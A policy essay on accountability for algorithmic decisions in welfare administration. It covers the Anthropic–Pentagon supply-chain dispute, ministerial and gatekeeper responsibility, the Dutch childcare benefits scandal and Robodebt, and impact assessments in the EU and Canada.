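California wants developers to keep tighter control of their models, while the Pentagon has objected to a supplier having too much control. Anthropic allowed the use of its Claude models for national security work but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and in March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, which led to an order to remove them within 180 days.

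In September a federal appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this requires no bad motive and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever.

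Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as meaning deliberate subversion or deception, and thought Congress had not meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. In August, a federal judge in California had already set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. She found that designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

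On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling interprets a law on national-security risks and does not decide what a benefits office may require of its suppliers. But a similar conflict could arise between a benefits office and a supplier. Under the five duties, a supplier should monitor its system, correct it and sometimes refuse a use. Each of these gives the supplier some influence over what the state can do.

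In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for state control on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which disagreed with the California judge. He says a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether its technology will be available when the military needs it. A democratic argument for state control is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers.

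An "all lawful uses" term is weak because somebody has to decide what is lawful. The Australian government kept Robodebt going for years after its own lawyers had raised doubts. A supplier bound by such a term could have refused to run an unlawful scheme, but only by challenging the government's view of the law and risking its other contracts.

For benefits systems, a contract can reduce the conflict by giving the supplier influence over new versions of the software but no control over the version in use. The supplier can state in advance which uses it will not support, and can offer corrections, while the authority tests each new version before adopting it. The supplier should not be able to stop payments to thousands of people by switching off the software. This arrangement would not have satisfied the Pentagon, which objected to the stated limits themselves. But a benefits authority that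 disagrees with a supplier's refusal can usually hire another company or write the software itself. If the supplier gave its reasons in writing, an ombudsman or a court can later ask why the authority went ahead.

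## What do policymakers and institutional gatekeepers owe?

Ministers and senior officials decide whether to go ahead with a system, even if its supplier objects in writing. They also set the goals, budgets and staffing that caseworkers have to work within. Procurement officers, lawyers, auditors, regulators, ombudsmen, members of parliament and judges are gatekeepers because they can use their approval, funding, audits or rulings to stop an authority from adopting a system or continuing to use it. Few of these policymakers and gatekeepers see individual claims, so holding them responsible for what happens to claimants requires an argument.

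### How much one decision at the top can change

Suppose a benefits authority receives 500,000 claims a year, and its fraud model flags the 20,000 that score above 80. Of these, 8,000 come from honest people, and reviewers wrongly refuse one in ten of them, or 800. The minister then promises parliament larger savings. To deliver them, the authority lowers the threshold to 70 and hires enough reviewers to keep the time per file the same. The model now flags 40,000 claims, 24,000 of them from honest people. Reviewers still wrongly refuse one in ten of these, which is now 2,400.

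Each of the 40 reviewers handles 1,000 files and wrongly refuses about 60 people, so 27 reviewers would have to stop making wrongful refusals entirely to offset the 1,600 extra refusals that followed from the new threshold. If the minister had not paid for more staff, each reviewer would also have had half as much time per file.

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the mistake of looking for accountability in the final review, after officials have already settled the goals, the data and the trade-offs. He separates administrative errors, such as bad calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide how to weigh fairness against efficiency. Setting the threshold at 70 involves both kinds of judgement. An analyst can estimate how many honest people it will flag, but an elected politician should decide whether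 the savings justify flagging them. The final review is still useful, since the reviewers in this example clear 21,600 honest claimants.

de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, offer administrators a way to weigh such choices. They hold that the moral reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size, so avoiding wrongful refusals should come before modest gains in efficiency. A harm also counts for more if it would not have happened otherwise, as is true of the 1,600 extra refusals. It may be permissible if the person deserves it, if the person consents, or if it prevents a greater harm. Honest claimants neither deserve a refusal nor consent to one, so the minister would have to show that the savings prevent something worse. She might manage this if the money kept another benefit going. The framework cannot tell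 her exactly how much more the harm should count, because its creators adjusted the weight until it matched their verdicts on familiar philosophical examples.

### Three grounds for holding them responsible

Policymakers are traditionally held responsible because of their place in a hierarchy. In Britain, a minister answers to parliament for what her department does, including things she knew nothing about. The home secretary David Maxwell Fyfe explained the limits of this convention in 1954, after a colleague resigned over officials' mishandling of farmland at Crichel Down. A minister must defend an official who carried out her orders or followed her policy. She need not defend conduct that she disapproved of and did not know about, but she must still tell parliament what went wrong.

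A minister's position in the hierarchy is grounds for holding her answerable for a scheme, but not for blaming her. Blaming her requires showing what she did herself, for example that she ordered the scheme, ignored a warning or let staff know that warnings were unwelcome. The Robodebt commission's findings against ministers concerned their own conduct, namely what they had told cabinet or the public. A minister can satisfy the convention of ministerial responsibility by resigning, but that may change nothing for claimants.

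The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a different basis for responsibility, the social connection model, for cases where injustice arises from many people acting within accepted rules. In one of her examples, a single mother named Sandy faces homelessness even though no landlord or agent has treated her unlawfully. Young argued that everyone whose actions help sustain such a situation shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the situation, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others.

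Young's model assigns responsibility to people outside the minister's chain of command, such as members of parliament who vote for harsh penalties and voters who demand a crackdown. She did not think this responsibility made them blameworthy, and she reserved blame for people who had done something wrong. The model gives members of parliament a reason to amend a harsh law even if they voted for it in good faith, but it is hard to say when they have done enough.

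Luciano Floridi proposed "faultless responsibility" in 2016 for harms that result from many steps, each harmless in itself. By default, everyone whose actions helped cause the harm bears full responsibility, whatever they intended. Floridi adapted the idea partly from strict liability and partly from the way engineers train neural networks, by passing an error back through the layers and adjusting each one. People who know in advance that they will all be held responsible have a reason to watch what the others are doing.

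Under this rule, if nine teams contributed to a wrongful refusal, each would have to do all it could to put things right, rather than a ninth of the work. This is sensible for repair, because the claimant cannot wait for an inquiry to divide up the fault, but it would be a bad way to assign blame because it ignores what each person knew and could control.

The same minister could therefore owe different things depending on the facts. If she approved the threshold of 70 after reading a forecast of the extra wrongful refusals, she may well deserve blame. If her officials hid the forecast, she owes parliament an explanation and claimants a remedy, but the officials are to blame. If the forecast was careful but wrong, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but everyone who contributed should help correct the system.

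### What each gatekeeper can stop

A gatekeeper's duties depend on what she can stop and what she could find out. The table sets a reasonable standard for each.

| Gatekeeper | What they can stop | What they must know | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement officers | The purchase | What caseworkers need to see, and how the supplier tested the system | Signing a contract that denies the authority access to test results |
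| Government lawyers | Usually nothing alone, but they can refuse to call a scheme lawful and take the matter higher | What the system does at each step, and what the statute allows | Softening or withholding advice that their superiors do not want |
| Auditors | Rarely the system itself, but they can publish findings that make it hard to defend | Error rates that do not rest on the authority's own verdicts | Checking the savings but not the wrongful decisions |
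| Data protection authorities | The use of personal data | Which data the system uses, and why | Accepting the authority's description without inspecting the system |
| Ombudsmen | Nothing by order, but they can investigate, recommend and publicise | Whether many complaints have the same cause | Settling complaints one at a time and missing the pattern |
| Parliaments | The law, the funding and ultimately the government | What the law does to someone who makes a small mistake | Passing a law despite clear warnings, or not following up reports of harm |
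| Courts | A decision, and sometimes the rule or method behind it | How the authority reached the decision, and how many others it reached the same way | Accepting the authority's reading of the law without considering what it does to people |

Procurement officers can stop a system when it is easiest to do so, before any office depends on it. Santoro wants them to award a contract only if the supplier shows that the system keeps to limits the government has set. These limits would cover the system's goals and data, when it may act alone, and when the authority must retrain or pause it. For example, a contract could require that a fraud model be paused if officials overturn more than a set share of refusals on appeal. But an authority that builds its own system, as the Dutch benefits department did, may never involve a procurement officer, so somebody else has to make these checks.

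Legal advice works only if it reaches someone who will act on it. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated draft guide, tells departments to consult their legal services unit. But consultation is not enough. Government lawyers raised the central doubt about Robodebt before the scheme began, and it went ahead anyway. A minister should have to receive the advice in writing and record her reply, so that an inquiry can later find out who knew.

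Auditors and regulators often act late. Michigan's auditors reported on the appeals the agency had lost only after it had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. The Dutch tax authority wrongly denied using nationality to select applicants, and the data protection authority published its findings on the issue three years later. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand access to data and premises and ban the processing. It should use these powers early when it can easily check a denial against the model.

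The Dutch National Ombudsman has a better record. In 2013 it reported on the harm caused by the government's debt collection, and in 2015 on the need to consider individual circumstances, two years before its report on childcare benefits. It could not order anyone to act on these reports, so responsibility for the delay lies mainly with the ministers and members of parliament who received them. But its deputy had doubts about the department's risk rules in 2013, and the Ombudsman should have followed up on them using real data.

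### The Dutch parliament and courts

Dutch members of parliament had clear warnings. When they considered the law on income-related benefits in 2004–05, the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules when applying them would treat someone unreasonably harshly. Dutch social security laws generally have such a clause, but the government left it out, and parliament passed the law without it.

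In 2013, after the Bulgarian fraud case, the government proposed tougher enforcement and penalties. The junior finance minister warned that innocent people could suffer, but most members of parliament wanted even stricter rules. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken claimants' legal position and that haste could prevent proper scrutiny. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the fraud.

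Members who later investigated the treatment of parents had a better excuse for not knowing, because ministers routinely withheld documents, saying they contained officials' personal views on policy. But a few members kept asking and helped bring about the 2020 inquiry, which suggests that others could have done more.

The Council of State also contains the country's highest administrative court. For years, this court held that the law required the tax authority to reclaim the whole benefit, and it overruled lower courts that had read the law more leniently. These rulings left parents in debt. They also confirmed to the tax authority that the law demanded its all-or-nothing approach, which removed a reason to reconsider it. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could and should take proportionality into account. It has since acknowledged that it failed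 to protect parents as it should have.

Scholars disagree about whether the statute or its interpreters did more harm. Some say parliament wrote a draconian law, and others say the law always left room for mercy. The 2019 ruling supports the second view, which makes the court's earlier rulings look worse. But parliament could have added a hardship clause in any of those years, so the court's mistake does not excuse parliament's inaction.

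### Can officials still justify what they do?

Parliaments and courts hold officials to account mainly by examining their reasons. *The moral inversion of administrative AI* (2025) argues that administrative AI is moving towards solving problems without human intervention, and that this challenges the way officials have traditionally legitimised their actions. It frames the argument in terms of regime values, the term in American writing on public administration for the values of the constitutional order that officials swear to uphold.

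*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that because algorithms work through statistical regularities, they can obscure responsibility, mishandle unusual cases and weaken people's claim to individual consideration. The article therefore treats as constitutional the question of which decisions a government may standardise and which must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights.

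Such an inversion might happen in a benefits office. Officials have traditionally defended a refusal by showing that the law supports it and that they considered the claimant's circumstances. Speed and savings matter, but only as ways of doing this well. Suppose the department instead defends its system by citing its speed and savings, and defends each refusal by saying that the system produced it. Efficiency has then become the justification, and the department sees a claimant with unusual circumstances as a source of delay.

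This can happen without AI, as it did when Dutch officials reclaimed entire benefits over a missing signature, and using AI does not make it inevitable. A program that shows which payslip and which section of the law led to a refusal may give a claimant better reasons than a hurried official would. Much depends on what policymakers accept as a justification when they approve a system. *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* holds that they should put democratic values and administrators' accountability before efficiency.

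### Approval before use

Green proposes a procedure he calls institutional oversight for deciding whether an agency should use an algorithm. Before using one for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify doing so in a written report.

The report would first address whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and rigorous, transparent tests show the algorithm to be accurate and fair, the agency can leave most of the decision-making to software. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should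 also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would then have to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. It would first run quick experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who will use the system. After launch it would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The experiments with officials matter most, because members of the public don't have an official's caseload, so good results with them could be misleading.

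Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses their reports at a public meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. This gives the public less power than a council vote does, because the agency makes the decision, although courts can review whether it responded to the comments.

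Green wants debate after a failure to focus on why the agency adopted the system rather than on what the caseworker missed. If leaders introduce a flawed algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it, he argues, they should not be allowed to blame staff for failing at a task nobody should have expected of them. His procedure would also leave a record of who approved the system and what they knew, which would make it much easier to meet the tracing condition.

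People who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and a long approval process lets those mistakes continue for longer. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its work in other ways. He is right, but the agency may not do so. The approving body should therefore ask for the error rate of the current process as well as the algorithm's.

### Impact assessments in the EU and Canada

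None of the rules Green surveyed in 2022 required an agency to test how people work with an algorithm before using it, or to get public approval. Newer rules come closer to requiring such tests than to requiring public approval.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but they do not need its approval or have to show that the human oversight works.

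An authority can refer to its data protection impact assessment where that already covers the same issues. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut, because in practice data protection assessments tend to focus on data security. Such an assessment can miss serious harm caused by a benefit formula if everyone's data is secure.

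These assessments will also not be required for some time. The main high-risk duties apply from December 2027, and EDRi notes that public authorities have a separate transition period until August 2030. In 2025 the European Commission was still preparing a template for the assessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a few member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact by the summer of 2026, a year after the deadline for setting up their authorities.

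The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways to reduce them. The answers produce an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else named by the head of the department, is responsible for completing and releasing the assessment before the system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added a duty to approve the assessment. Older systems had until June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework.

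The duty to approve attaches a senior official's name to the decision, which helps with answerability, but she is approving her own programme. The undated draft guide would have sent systems at levels II and III to a government-wide review board, and those at level IV to both that board and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, so the decision would still have stayed within the executive.

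### What assessments and registers reveal

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the Canadian assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. The immigration department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of overrides, but many of these documents are not public, and it gives little detail about what information the model uses.

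In an outside review, the National Research Council, a federal research body, suggested that the department try more complex models. The department replied that it preferred decision trees because it could explain them. This exchange was useful because anyone who later questions the choice can find a reason for it. But the review dealt mainly with how staff built the model, and much less with how officers decide.

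Das and colleagues also read what applicants wrote on Reddit. One user said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa partly for lack of money, although the friend had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared waiting times and guessed at what officers wanted to see. The posts show that applicants were still guessing at the criteria after the government had published its assessment. They cannot establish that the sorting system caused any refusal or delay, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to post.

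Registers cover more systems in less depth. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the federal AI register that Canada published in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, although some of the others may have had nothing to report. Government staff were the users of 86 per cent of the systems. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used, and few explained how the department trained staff to interpret the output or what discretion staff kept. A reader can learn that a system exists and who built it, but often not whether anyone can overrule it. Das and colleagues fear that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise".

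Neither study measures whether publication led to fewer wrong decisions. The evidence so far suggests that these tools make departments write something down, but that what they write often has too little detail for a claimant or a court to use.

### Could more gatekeepers make things worse?

If lawyers, auditors, regulators and a council all review a system, each may assume that another has found the faults. The scandal at the Dutch tax authority shows that overlapping controls can also create new faults. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe studied the scandal with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how the parts of a system interact.

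Several of the authority's divisions could enter and change warnings about people in a central database, each by its own standards. Caseworkers could not tell who had entered a warning or acted on it. The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models sent any new signal about them to a caseworker, and until 2019 the authority trained and tested these models on data from the list. Being on the list therefore made a further finding of fraud more likely, whether or not that finding was correct. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

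A third fault was that debt collectors misunderstood a box marked "1x1". Staff used it to show that a case needed further assessment, but the collectors thought it meant proven fraud and denied the people in those cases a personal payment plan.

All three faults arose where people shared work without shared rules or a common understanding. This is a reason to give gatekeepers different questions and to put one senior official in charge of coordinating their work. The lawyer should ask whether the system is lawful, the auditor how often it is wrong, and the council whether its purpose is worth the harm. The official should make sure that a warning from one reaches the others. Floridi's rule could make matters worse if an agency used it instead of dividing the work this way, because people who are all fully responsible may still wait for one another to act.

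Reviewers may also lack skill or independence. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often carried out Canada's early assessments, and that the quality improved when lawyers and specialists in the field took part. Independence is harder to secure. A Government of Canada (2025) guide to peer review is written for departments that commission reviews of their own systems, and a reviewer who hopes for more such work has a reason to be lenient. An audit office or a parliamentary committee could choose the reviewers instead. In the EU, equality bodies and similar watchdogs could provide an independent check, but EDRi warns that the recent amendments make them rely more on the market surveillance authority for documents, which could delay their work.

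The most serious worry is that approval becomes a formality. The Dutch benefits department approved a privacy assessment of its model only after it had stopped using the model. A council with a full agenda might approve every report its departments submit, and a minister could then cite the vote as proof that the system was sound. Green's requirement of evidence makes this harder, because a council member can ask to see the experimental results without understanding the model.

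Approval should also expire. A council could approve a fraud model for two years and specify what would end the approval sooner, such as more than one wrongful refusal for every 1,000 eligible claimants. The head of the agency would then have to report the actual figure, and the council members who voted for the model would have to decide in public whether to keep it.
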